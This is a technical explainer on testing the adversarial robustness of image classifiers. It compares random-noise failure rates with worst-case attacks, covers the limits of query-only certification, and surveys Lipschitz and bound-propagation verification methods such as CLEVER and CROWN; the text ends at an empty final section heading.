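A classifier can fail on only one random perturbation in a billion and still fail every time an attacker chooses the perturbation, even if the attacker can change each colour value only a sixteenth as much as the random perturbations can. This can happen even with a linear classifier, whose failures all lie on the far side of one flat boundary rather than in a hidden cluster like the "truck" images.

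### Random changes mostly cancel

A two-class linear classifier multiplies each of the d input numbers by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The total is the margin, and the label changes when it drops below zero. Suppose all the weights have the same size w, some positive and some negative. An attacker who may change each number by up to ε lowers the numbers with positive weights and raises the others. Each change of ε lowers the margin by εw, so all d changes together lower it by εdw.

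Uniform noise moves each number by a random amount between −ε and ε, with a standard deviation of ε/√3. About half of these changes raise the margin and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels. The variances add up, which gives the total shift a standard deviation of εw√(d/3). The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of

εdw / ( εw√(d/3) ) = √(3d).

For any square colour image, the factor equals three times the width in pixels. It is 96 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and 672 for the 224-pixel photographs that ImageNet networks usually take.

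Suppose an attacker can flip the label of a CIFAR-10 image with changes of size ε/16. The margin is then 96/16 = 6 standard deviations of the random shift, and uniform noise of the full size ε exceeds it about once in a billion draws. If ε is 16/255, the attacker changes every colour value by one step on the 0 to 255 scale, which nobody would notice. A tester who adds random noise of up to 16 steps will almost never see the label change.

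Ten thousand queries without a failure show with 99% confidence that p is at most 0.046%, but for this classifier that rules out only attacks smaller than ε/29. Splitting methods can test much lower limits on p, such as the 10^−35 that Tit and colleagues used on MNIST digits. A linear classifier with equal weights and 784 inputs could meet even that limit and still be fooled by an attack about a quarter of the size tested.

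The gap depends on how the weights are distributed. The attacker shifts the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, while the random shift has a standard deviation of ε/√3 times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio of the first to the second drops from 96 to about 77 if the weights follow a bell curve. It drops to 1.7 if only one weight is nonzero, because the random changes to other pixels can no longer cancel each other out. If an attack of size ε/16 defeats this single-weight classifier too, it fails on 47% of random perturbations. Classifiers that are equally vulnerable to attack can therefore have random failure rates as different as 47% and one in a billion, and a tester who sees only labels doesn't know which kind of classifier they are testing.

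### Boundaries that are only roughly flat

Real networks have curved boundaries between classes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how curved a boundary can be before the argument fails. Let r be the L2 distance from an image to the nearest point of the boundary, and d the number of input values. A step in a random direction has to be about √d times r to change the label, or 55 times r for a CIFAR-10 image, because a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest path.

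They also analyse an attacker who gets m random directions and may combine them freely. The required distance is then about √(d/m) times r. With 31 directions, 1% of the 3,072, this is only about ten times r. On four image networks, with 1,000 images each, the formula was accurate to within 10% on average for every m they tried, from d down to 1% of d.

The proof assumes that the boundary between each pair of neighbouring classes is smooth and nearly flat. To measure flatness, Fawzi and colleagues look for the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point without crossing it. For a two-class problem with 3,072 inputs and 31 random directions, their condition requires every such ball to have a radius of at least about 1,200 times r, for a result that holds with 80% probability. For a single random direction, the case that matters for noise, the required radius is about 17 million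 times r, because some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary, which must then stay flat for a very long way. No one can check this condition on a real network. Fawzi and colleagues instead looked at two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries were nearly flat except where three classes meet.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) make a milder assumption in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They assume that, with high probability, the boundary stays between two parallel planes around the boundary point closest to the image, at least as far out as the noise reaches. This lets them extend the result to uniform noise in any Lp distance from L1 to L∞, and to Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlations. They note that a classifier that uses a single input number is an exception.

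In experiments with pure noise on VGG-19, a 19-layer network, they searched for the noise level at which 1.5% of draws change the label. For 200 ImageNet photographs, their formula predicted this level well from the size of the smallest successful attack. In a second experiment, on 30,000 photographs, they added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels and searched for the level with a 15% failure rate. This level was mostly between 0.5 and 2 times √d · r, as predicted, although images with large white areas sometimes tolerated more. These results are good evidence that the boundaries are flat enough for the formula to work at failure rates of 1.5% or 15%. They don't show that it works at failure rates near one in a billion, which a tester would need to know.

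Even noise designed to cause errors succeeds far less often than an attack. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the search for the worst noise distribution in 2026, compared three kinds of perturbation of up to 8/255 on a ResNet-18. Uniform noise changed the label in 0.7% of cases, the learned noise distributions changed it in 5% to 13.5%, depending on what the noise could adapt to, and a ten-step gradient attack succeeded on 93.7% of images. At 4/255, the gradient attack still succeeded on 65% of images, while uniform noise four times as large caused errors in under 3% of cases.

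### From errors in noise to nearby attacks

The same geometry can run in reverse, from a measured failure rate to the distance of the nearest adversarial example. This is the argument of *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). Suppose the tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and the boundary is flat. If a share p of the noisy copies fails, the boundary lies at a distance of

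r = σ · z(p),

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability p. For p = 1%, z is 2.33. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 55σ from the original, so the nearest adversarial example is about 24 times closer than the noise. On this view adversarial examples need no special explanation. A network that makes any errors in noise should be expected to have them.

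Part of the argument holds whatever the shape of the boundary. A theorem about Gaussian noise shows that if 1% of noisy copies fail, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of a failure. But an attacker usually starts from the clean image, and extending the result to that image requires a roughly flat boundary. For example, a classifier could label everything within 57σ of the airplane photograph correctly and everything beyond that wrongly. About 1% of noisy copies would fail, and a typical noisy copy would be less than 2σ from a failure, yet no change shorter than 57σ would make the clean photograph fail.

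Training on noise doesn't remove the errors that the argument starts from. The researchers estimated the failure rates of noise-trained networks around every CIFAR-10 test image and still found many errors around most of them, so the remaining errors did not come from a few difficult images.

The argument is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. A tester who finds failures in noise has good reason to expect much smaller adversarial examples. If the tester finds none, the result is only an upper limit on p, and converting that limit into a safe distance is valid only if the boundary is flat. A thin spike of failures close to the image would make the calculated distance too large while leaving p almost unchanged.

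### Adversarial hardness

Baluta and colleagues tested how closely random failures correspond to deliberate attacks. They define an image's adversarial hardness as the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO still returns "yes". With their settings of θ = η = 0.1%, a "yes" means that the failure rate is at most 0.2%, with 99% confidence. They compared this size with the smallest perturbations found by two white-box attacks, PGD and C&W. PGD (projected gradient descent) follows the gradient step by step and moves the image back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. C&W searches for the smallest L2 change that causes a misclassification.

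Across 38 networks, with 25 images each, the average Pearson correlation between hardness and attack size was 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for C&W. (A value of 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.) These correlations are high for a method that uses only queries. The averages were lower, at 0.72 and 0.65, for the five large ImageNet networks. The lowest single value was 0.386, for an MNIST network and C&W. Baluta and colleagues report that every correlation is significant at the 1% level, but with 25 images a correlation of 0.386 arises by chance about 6% of the time. They also left out images on which the attack failed.

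If both sizes roughly follow normal distributions, a correlation of 0.858 means that ranking two randomly chosen images by hardness gives the right order about 83% of the time. A tester with limited time could use hardness to decide which images to attack first.

The correlation between hardness and attack size gives no bound on the smallest attack for any single image. First, correlation ignores scale. For linear classifiers with equal weights and 3,072 inputs, the noise level with a 0.1% failure rate is always 31 times the size of the smallest attack. The correlation would be a perfect 1, but reading hardness as a safe distance would overestimate that distance by a factor of 31. Second, even with the scale known, a correlation of 0.858 leaves about half of the original spread in attack sizes unexplained, and an attacker can pick the images whose smallest attack is smaller than predicted.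 Baluta and colleagues caution that hardness is not the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

They do suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks, but each of their correlations compares images within one network. Comparing networks also requires both to have the same scale factor, which with 3,072 inputs can range from about 1 to 31 even among linear classifiers.

### Training for one kind of robustness and testing for the other

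The training method can change this scale factor a great deal. PRBench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025, measured both kinds of robustness on networks that differ only in how they were trained. These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Failure rate, uniform noise of 0.03 | Failure rate, uniform noise of 0.12 |
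|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 2.36% | 52.9% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 0.88% | 29.5% |
| Worst of 20 noisy copies | 89.9% | 0% | 1.33% | 31.7% |
| PGD attacks | 83.8% | 46.3% | 0.37% | 5.2% |

Training on noise cut the random failure rate by nearly two thirds but did nothing against AutoAttack. Training on PGD attacks helped with both. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in most of their 229 models and concluded that training against attacks usually makes a model robust to noise too, but training on noise does not usually make it robust to attacks.

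When two networks have different architectures, the one that fails less often on random perturbations can be the less robust to attack. ViT-B, a large image transformer, fails on only 0.49% of random perturbations of size 0.03 after training on noise, but AutoAttack defeats it on every image. The ALP-trained ResNet-18 from the earlier comparison has a higher random failure rate, 0.73%, but still classifies 48.4% of images correctly under attack.

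Relying on attacks instead can mislead, because a weak attack can make a defenceless network look fairly robust. The network in the third row still classifies 41.8% of images correctly against ten steps of PGD and 33.5% against twenty, but none against C&W or AutoAttack.

PGD training also lowers ordinary accuracy by 11 percentage points, so "for free" is too generous. PRBench's noise figures don't reflect this drop because they count only images that the network labels correctly without noise. Multiplying each network's clean accuracy by the share of labels that survive the noise gives a rough overall score. At a noise level of 0.03, the noise-trained ResNet-18 gets about 93% of images right and the PGD-trained one about 84%. The PGD-trained network overtakes the other only somewhere between 0.08 and 0.10. At 0.12, it gets about 80% right and the noise-trained one about 66%.

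This probably explains why Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their 2019 work on statistically robust classification, where errors on clean images do count. Under noise of about 8/255, their noise-trained network classified 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and their PGD-trained network 88.1%. But the PGD-trained network also classified 88.1% of clean images correctly, so the noise did not reduce its overall accuracy. Under attack, its accuracy was 40.1%, compared with 0.2% for the noise-trained network. The two papers' findings about how the networks behave are consistent, but their definitions of robustness differ on whether a mistake on a clean image should count against it.

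Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random perturbations. But judging by the overall scores, someone who expects only mild noise and no attackers would do better with plain noise training, which also takes a tenth of the time.

### Accidents and opponents

The random failure rate is most useful when nobody is trying to fool the system. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses diseases from scans, where noise varies with the equipment in each hospital. One network might withstand every possible perturbation on 80% of scans but often fail in ordinary noise on the other 20%. Another might have adversarial examples around far more scans but get 95% of noisy scans right. The first network would score better on a worst-case measure, which depends on only the worst point in each perturbation set, but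 patients would be better off with the second.

Some real disturbances behave like the noise in the theory. Storing an image with fewer brightness levels changes every pixel by a small rounding error, which engineers often model as uniform noise. Using this approximation, Franceschi and colleagues predicted how coarsely they could round ImageNet photographs before VGG-19's label changed. The prediction roughly matched the results on 8,000 photographs. Most kept their label with only eight brightness levels, although they were visibly degraded.

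Wear and weather can differ from independent pixel noise, because their effects on different pixels are correlated. Random changes are harmless to the linear classifier only because they cancel. Suppose all its weights are positive, and fog shifts the brightness of every pixel by the same amount, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The changes then don't cancel, and a classifier that an attacker can fool with a change of ε/16 per pixel fails 47% of the time. The random failure rate is still the right measure here, but the tester has to sample fog, because a test with independent pixel noise would miss the problem.

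p is the wrong measure when someone is searching for failures, because it describes perturbations that the attacker won't use. The attacker doesn't need better access than the tester. With score access to the linear classifier, 3,073 queries are enough to learn the sign of every weight, after which the attack of size ε/16 always works. Random sampling at sixteen times that size would take about a billion queries to find its first failure. An attacker could also use only 32 queries to try 31 random directions and combine them into a perturbation about ten times as long as the shortest one that works. Random noise of that length would succeed about once in 80 million attempts.

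The random failure rate does limit the success of attackers who simply submit noisy images, a group that Wang and colleagues mention in their 2026 paper. Even then, the tester has to account for the number of attempts, since a failure rate of 0.1% gives someone with 1,000 tries a 63% chance of at least one success. The tester learns more about the risk from more capable attackers by attacking the classifier than by adding to the random sample, although a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

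## Can queries alone prove that no adversarial example exists?

Queries can prove that no adversarial example exists only if the tester tries every member of the perturbation set or already knows something about which classifiers are possible. Suppose a tester submits a million altered airplane photographs and the classifier labels all of them "airplane". A second classifier could be identical except that it labels one unsubmitted image in the perturbation set "truck". That image is an adversarial example, but both classifiers would give the same million answers, so the tester cannot tell which one they queried.

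Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because both classifiers give the same answers and the tester would therefore choose the same next query for either. Scores don't help either, since the second classifier can return the original scores everywhere except at that one image. Even if the scores must vary continuously, they can differ in a spike narrow enough to fit between the queries, although a known Lipschitz constant would limit how narrow the spike could be.

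The argument fails if every possible image has been queried. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every input proves a software function correct if it has finitely many inputs. Levy and colleagues did this for single-character typing errors. The number of possible digital photographs of a given size is also finite. If only one of the 3,072 colour values may change, there are 783,360 altered copies, which would take about 40 minutes to query at 0.003 seconds each. If two may change, there are about 300 billion, which would take 29 years. If every value may change by up to 0.04, there are about 10^4,062.

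### Zero and almost zero look the same

If each random query has probability p of finding a failure, n independent queries all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million and n is 10,000, this probability is about 99%, so the results will nearly always look the same as those of a classifier that never fails. A larger sample can detect smaller values of p, but if p is below about 0.01/n, the chance of finding no failures is still at least 99%.

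To prove that no adversarial example exists, a tester would have to rule out values of p far smaller than any sample can detect. If every colour value may change by up to 0.04, in whole steps, a single adversarial image has a probability of about 10^−4,062 under uniform noise. The lowest cut-off Webb and colleagues used for splitting was about 10^−109. If the inputs can be any real numbers, a single point has probability zero, so even knowing that p is exactly zero would not rule out an adversarial example.

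A clever search may do no better than random sampling. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses a classifier for which each input is independently assigned to be a failure with probability p. The answer for one input then gives no information about any other, so n queries find a failure with probability at most np, however the tester chooses them. For 10,000 queries and p = 10^−9, that is one in 100,000. Well-chosen queries worked much better against the linear classifier in the previous section because all its failures lay beyond one flat boundary.

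### Certification with a fixed budget

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out what kind of structure makes a proof possible. Their tester knows a class H of possible classifiers and has label-only access to one unknown member h. The tester draws m inputs from the distribution on which the classifier will operate, makes at most q queries and estimates R(h), the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels or that have an adversarial example. The class is certifiable if some procedure achieves

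Pr[ |estimate − R(h)| < η ] ≥ 1 − α

for every η and α, every classifier in H and every distribution of inputs, where m and q depend only on η and α. (R(h) includes ordinary mistakes, so the tester also needs the true labels, which Ashtiani and colleagues leave out of their definition.)

The tester therefore has to fix the budget without knowing how complicated the classifier's boundary will be. For η = 1 percentage point and α = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 18,400 sampled inputs, whatever the classifier. Deciding whether each input has an adversarial example is harder than sampling the inputs.

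### A diamond has corners and a disc does not

In the simplest example, an image consists of two numbers and the classifier has one straight boundary, with "airplane" on one side and "bird" on the other. The points within L1 distance 1 of the image form a diamond. A line that cuts into the diamond must separate at least one corner from the centre, so the tester only has to query the centre and the four corners. If all five answers are "airplane", they prove that the whole diamond is "airplane", with no probability of error. Testing 18,400 such images takes about 92,000 queries.

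With L2 distance, the diamond becomes a disc, and the class is no longer certifiable. A line can cut off a sliver anywhere along the disc's edge. The tester may also query points outside the disc, and if the four corners of a surrounding square are all "airplane", the disc contains no adversarial example. But a line that cuts off a corner of the square may or may not reach the disc, and the closer it runs to the disc's edge, the more queries the tester needs to determine whether it does.

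Ashtiani and colleagues prove this by imagining an opponent who answers the queries without first choosing a boundary. If the image is at the origin, any boundary that misses it has an equation of the form ax + by + 1 = 0, which corresponds to a point (a, b) on a second sheet of paper. The boundary's distance from the image is 1/√(a² + b²). The point therefore lies on a circle of radius 1 if the boundary just touches the disc, outside the circle if the boundary cuts the disc, and inside the circle if the boundary misses the disc.

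Each query divides the second sheet along a straight line. Boundaries on one side would produce the answer "airplane", and those on the other would produce "bird". The opponent can always give an answer that leaves a region containing a piece of the circle, because when a line cuts such a region in two, at least one part still contains a piece of the circle. However many queries the tester makes, the remaining region contains boundaries that cut the disc and boundaries that miss it, so the opponent can choose one that contradicts the tester's verdict.

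The published proof covers only testers who follow a fixed rule. Ashtiani and colleagues leave random choices to future work, but these would not help. With n yes-or-no answers, a fixed rule can lead to fewer than 2^n different queries, and their dividing lines cross the circle in a limited number of places. If the opponent picks a random point on the circle and moves it slightly inwards or outwards, the tester can almost never tell which way it moved.

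### Certifying with some tolerance

Ashtiani and colleagues therefore propose a tolerant version, with an inner disc of radius 1 and an outer disc of radius 1 + γ. The estimate only has to be at least R(h) for the inner disc minus η and at most R(h) for the outer disc plus η. An image whose nearest failure is between the two edges may count either way, much as PROVERO may give either answer when p is between θ and θ + η.

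The tester can now query the corners of a regular polygon whose sides touch the inner disc and whose corners lie within the outer one. If all the corners have the same label as the centre, the inner disc is safe. If one doesn't, it is an adversarial example within the outer disc. A polygon with k corners whose sides touch a circle of radius 1 has its corners at distance 1/cos(π/k) from the centre, so k has to satisfy

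1/cos(π/k) ≤ 1 + γ.

If the outer radius is 1% larger, 23 corners are enough, and if it is 0.1% larger, 71 are enough, so ten times the precision takes only about three times as many queries.

Tolerance doesn't help with every class of classifiers. Suppose the tester knows that the classifier labels exactly one point of the plane "truck" and everything else "airplane". The tester only has to decide whether that point lies inside the inner disc or outside the outer one, but after any finite number of "airplane" answers, both are still possible.

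These single-point classifiers are simpler than straight boundaries as measured by VC dimension, a standard measure of the largest number of points that a class's members can label in every possible combination. Straight boundaries can label three points in all eight ways, unless the points lie in a line, but cannot label any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Single-point classifiers can give one point either label but cannot label two points "truck" at once, so their VC dimension is 1. A finite VC dimension guarantees that a learner can find a nearly optimal member of the class from a limited number of examples. It doesn't guarantee certifiability, because a certifier must not overlook an exceptional point, even one that comes up so rarely that a learner can ignore it.

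### Witness sets

The diamond's centre and corners are a witness set, a set of points whose labels determine whether the input has an adversarial example, for every classifier in the class. A class is certifiable if every input has a witness set no larger than a fixed limit.

Ashtiani and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a class to have finite witness sets. For an input labelled "airplane", the relevant parts of the perturbation set are those that some classifier in the class could label "bird". If there are finitely many smallest parts, and every other part contains one of them, then one query in each smallest part is enough. The same has to hold with the labels swapped. The proof relies on every part containing a smallest one, but the theorem as printed omits this condition. For single-point classifiers, each point of the disc is a smallest part, so there are infinitely many.

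### Corners in 3,072 dimensions

A finite witness set can still be far too large to query. In d dimensions, an L1 ball has 2d corners. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the ball has 6,144 corners, which a tester can query in about 18 seconds. An L∞ ball has 2^d corners, because each colour value can go up or down. A flat boundary can cut off any one of these corners without the others, so a witness set would have to include all 2^3,072 of them.

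If the boundary is flat, a tester who adapts each query to earlier answers doesn't need the whole list. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier method by Lowd and Meek that estimates a flat boundary with d line searches. The tester can then calculate which corner the boundary is most likely to cut off and query it.

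Nelson and colleagues study a broader family, in which one of two classes fills a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the original input's class is the convex one, querying the 2d corners of an L1 ball is still enough, because a convex region that contains all the corners contains everything between them. For L2 and L∞ distance, however, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with d, even if each query can depend on earlier answers. A ball with a thin cap removed is still convex, and so is a cube with one corner sliced off, so we can infer little about the rest of the surface from "airplane" answers in one place.

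For L2 distance, finding a failure at most 1 + t times as far away as the nearest one takes at least

( (1 + t)² / ((1 + t)² − 1) )^((d − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. With d = 3,072 and a factor of two (t = 1), this is more than 10^191.

The corners of an L1 ball also give a crude certificate for L∞ distance, because an L1 ball of radius r contains an L∞ ball of radius r/d. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so r can't exceed 1. Even if the classifier labels all 6,144 corners "airplane" and the "airplane" region is convex, the certificate covers changes of at most 1/3,072 per colour value, about a twelfth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

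Other kinds of knowledge can be much more useful. Suppose a bank's classifier approves or rejects loans, and the tester knows that raising any input number can never turn a rejection into an approval. For an approved applicant, the worst change of up to ε per number is then to raise every number by ε. If the classifier still approves, that single query proves that no change of up to ε per number leads to a rejection, however many input numbers there are.

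All of these proofs require the classifier to be of the assumed kind, and queries cannot establish that it is. Five "airplane" answers prove the diamond safe if the boundary is straight, but a classifier with a straight boundary and one stray "truck" point could give the same five answers. Further queries could not rule out stray points, because some points would still be unchecked. Evidence that the classifier is of the assumed kind has to come from another source, such as its design or weights. For neural networks, a description of the architecture may not rule out enough possibilities, because a large network can produce a narrow spike almost anywhere.

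### When a failed attack counts as proof

A tester who can't prove robustness may attack the classifier instead and take a failed attack as evidence of robustness. Ashtiani and colleagues define a perfect attacker for a class of classifiers as one that finds an adversarial example for every input that has one, whichever member of the class it attacks. If a perfect attacker fails on an input, that input has no adversarial example. If the attacker's queries are also fixed in advance, they form a witness set.

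Nobody has shown that the usual attacks always find an adversarial example when one exists for ordinary neural networks. PGD clearly does not, because on one of the PRBench networks AutoAttack found an adversarial example for every image where PGD had failed. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) notes that most defences without a proof have failed once someone tried a strong enough attack.

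Głuch and Urbanke also study how many queries an attacker needs. Their attacker knows the task and the training method and has unlimited computing power, but doesn't know the training data. After the queries, the attacker must commit to a perturbation for every possible input, and succeeds if this plan causes at least half as many errors as the best possible attack. With n yes-or-no answers, the attacker can end up with at most 2^n different plans. If no single plan works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced, all the plans together work against a share of at most 2^n · s. Success with probability 1 − α therefore requires

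n ≥ log₂( (1 − α)/s ).

This bound grows slowly. Even if s is one in a billion, it amounts to only 30 queries.

Głuch and Urbanke prove more for some training methods. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. On an artificial task with two parallel lines of data, an attacker who wants nearly the full effect needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples, because each stretch of the boundary depends only on the examples nearby. If the boundary were straight, two binary searches would roughly locate it, however many examples there were.

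Głuch and Urbanke's other example is a network that distinguishes points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. In a simplified model of its errors, the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the input dimension d. A low error rate does not prove that no adversarial example exists. In an earlier experiment with 500 input dimensions, a network for this task had an estimated error rate of 10^−20, yet changes of length 0.18 could make it fail on about half of all inputs.

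A lower bound on the number of queries needed to find an adversarial example gives some protection against an attacker who can make only a limited number of queries. But the bounds above assume that the attacker doesn't know the training data. An attacker who knows the data and can repeat the training exactly needs no queries.

The attacker also doesn't have to find the nearest adversarial example. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) covers the harder task of coming close to the nearest one. It proves that for any method with fewer than d queries, two classifiers exist that give identical answers but share no near-optimal adversarial example. Attacks on real networks can use any adversarial example within distance ε, and a successful attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024).

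Adversarial examples can also be practically impossible to find, even in a classifier that has one for every input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a classifier can be indistinguishable from a robust one to any efficient tester.

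## What would a Lipschitz constant or access to the weights add?

A tester who knows a Lipschitz constant for the margin can rule out every adversarial example within some distance of an image with a single query. Suppose the margin is m at the original image x and can change by at most L per unit of distance. At any altered image x′, it is then at least

m − L · ‖x′ − x‖.

If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation can reduce it by at most L times the perturbation's length. The label can't change while the margin is positive, so an image with margin m has no adversarial perturbation shorter than m/L. The clean airplane image has a margin of 0.86. If L is 10 per unit of L2 distance, every image within 0.086 of it is certain to be labeled "airplane". Without L, no practical number of queries could prove this. The tester also needs access to the scores, because the label alone doesn't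 reveal m.

A radius of 0.086 covers a change of 21 steps (out of 255) to a single colour value. A change of one step to each of the 3,072 values has an L2 length of 0.22, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

For a linear classifier, the certificate is exact. The equal-weight classifier that failed on one random perturbation in a billion has a Lipschitz constant in the L∞ norm equal to the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Dividing the margin by this sum gives ε/16, the size of the smallest successful attack.

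### Why proven constants are too large

A small network shows what happens when the classifier isn't linear. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) use it as a worked example in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, −3x₁ + 4x₂)
- k₁ = max(0, 4h₁ − 2h₂) and k₂ = max(0, 2h₁ + h₂)
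- output = −2k₁ + k₂

Let a positive output mean "airplane" and any other output mean "bird", so the output serves as the margin. At the input (0, 1), the margin is 6. The nearest input classified as "bird" is about (0.34, 0.66), at an L∞ distance of 0.341.

The standard way to prove a Lipschitz constant is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. For L∞ distance, a layer's bound is the largest sum of absolute weights in any of its units. The three layers have bounds of 7, 6 and 3, so the product is 126 and the certified distance is 6/126, or 0.048. The smallest valid constant is 41, about a third of the product. Multiplying assumes that all the layers reach their worst cases together, which they don't here.

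The excess compounds with depth. At the same rate per layer, the constant for a 16-layer network would be about 400 times too large. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls the bound from such products "very loose".

Even the smallest valid Lipschitz constant certifies a distance of only 0.146, less than half the true distance. The output changes at a rate of 41 in one part of the plane but only 7 near the input (0, 1). A constant for the immediate neighbourhood of that input would therefore certify a larger distance, but finding one requires knowing where the slope changes.

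### Estimating the constant from samples

A tester without the weights could estimate L by querying pairs of altered images and taking the steepest change in the margin. But no observed slope can exceed the smallest valid constant, so unless the estimate is exact, it is too low and the calculated radius is too large. The error is severe in high dimensions. For a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the largest of 10,000 slopes observed in random directions is typically about a fourteenth of the L2 constant.

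Weng and colleagues tested a slope-based method from 1996 on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. When the target was the runner-up class, the method estimated an average safe L2 radius of 2.2, but an attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.19.

Their own method, CLEVER, samples gradients instead of slopes:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a fixed distance of the image.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival class's score, and keep the length of the longest gradient.
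3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the maxima and use that upper end as L.
5. Divide the gap at the original image by L. The result is the CLEVER score, capped at the sampling distance.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution must belong to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit. Weng and colleagues argue that the maxima of a bounded gradient must therefore follow a reverse Weibull. This isn't quite right, because the maxima of some bounded quantities follow one of the other two families. The fit also passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly all images but, as with RoMA's bell curve, passing is little evidence about values beyond the largest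 one observed.

The attack results show that the score is not a reliable lower bound. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, it exceeded the L2 distance of a successful attack for 15 to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. But on a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, when the target was the runner-up class, the average score was 0.60, more than twice the attack's average distance of 0.26. One reason may be that CLEVER draws its points uniformly from an L2 ball of radius 5. Nearly all of them land close to the edge, much farther from the image than the adversarial examples the attacks found.

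### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER can fail without warning. His example rounds each input number to one of a fixed number of levels before passing it to an ordinary, fragile network. With 255 steps between 0 and 1, the rounding hardly affects the network's answers. But it makes the output flat almost everywhere, with jumps only at the edges of the steps, so the sampled gradients are all zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

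CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with very steep ramps that make the constant finite. If the ramps took up one part in 100 billion of each step, CLEVER's 512,000 sample points around a CIFAR-10 image would have about a 98% chance of missing all of them. Goodfellow points out that an estimate of a bound, which is what CLEVER gives, is not a bound. Rounding inside a computer can also hide gradients by accident, and a user who gets a good score can't tell whether this has happened.

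Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that their method is a white-box tool. A user who can see that the network rounds its input can keep the rounding when running the network but leave it out when computing the gradient. They tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, and the hidden gradients no longer inflated the score. With the runner-up class as target, the average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 when the images were first rounded to eight brightness levels and 0.115 when they were compressed as JPEG files.

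This answers Goodfellow's example but not the general objection. He had conceded that a user who knows about the staircase can remove it, and the reply includes no way to detect a problem nobody has noticed.

CLEVER needs gradients, which rules it out as a black-box test. Approximating its 512,000 gradients from scores would take about 1.6 billion queries per CIFAR-10 image, or 55 days at 0.003 seconds per query. If the scores change only in steps, small changes to the input would usually leave them unchanged, so most of the estimated gradients would be zero.

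### Following the ranges through the layers

With the weights, a tester can skip the Lipschitz constant and calculate which outputs the whole perturbation set can produce. The simplest method, interval propagation, computes each unit's range from the ranges in the previous layer. Suppose each input of the small network can change by up to 2. Then x₁ is between −2 and 2, and x₂ is between −1 and 3. This puts h₁ between 0 and 7 and h₂ between 0 and 18, and two more steps put the output between −56 and 32.

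The true range is −33 to 18.9. Interval propagation overestimates it because it bounds each unit separately, even though the units share inputs. An output of 32 would require both h₁ = 7 and h₂ = 18, but h₁ = 7 requires x₁ = 2 and h₂ = 18 requires x₁ = −2.

CROWN, a widely used method, keeps track of this dependence. If the number z entering a unit ranges from a negative l to a positive u, then max(0, z) never exceeds the straight line

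u · (z − l) / (u − l),

and never falls below zero. Replacing each bent function with straight lines like these turns the whole network into two linear functions of the original inputs, one above the true output and one below. The extremes of a linear function over a box are easy to calculate. For the small network, this gives a range of −42 to 24.3.

If the lower end is above zero, the label is proved safe. Applying each method to smaller boxes around (0, 1) gives the largest L∞ change it can certify:

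| Method | Certified change |
|---|---|
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 0.048 |
| Smallest valid Lipschitz constant | 0.146 |
| Interval propagation | 0.215 |
| CROWN | 0.261 |
| Distance to the nearest adversarial example | 0.341 |

When the lower end is negative, either an adversarial example exists or the bounds are too loose. A verifier can split the problem, for example by treating a unit as on in one case and off in the other, and calculate tighter bounds for each case. Enough splits will determine whether an adversarial example exists, but the number of cases can double with each unit split.

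### When the verifier gives no answer

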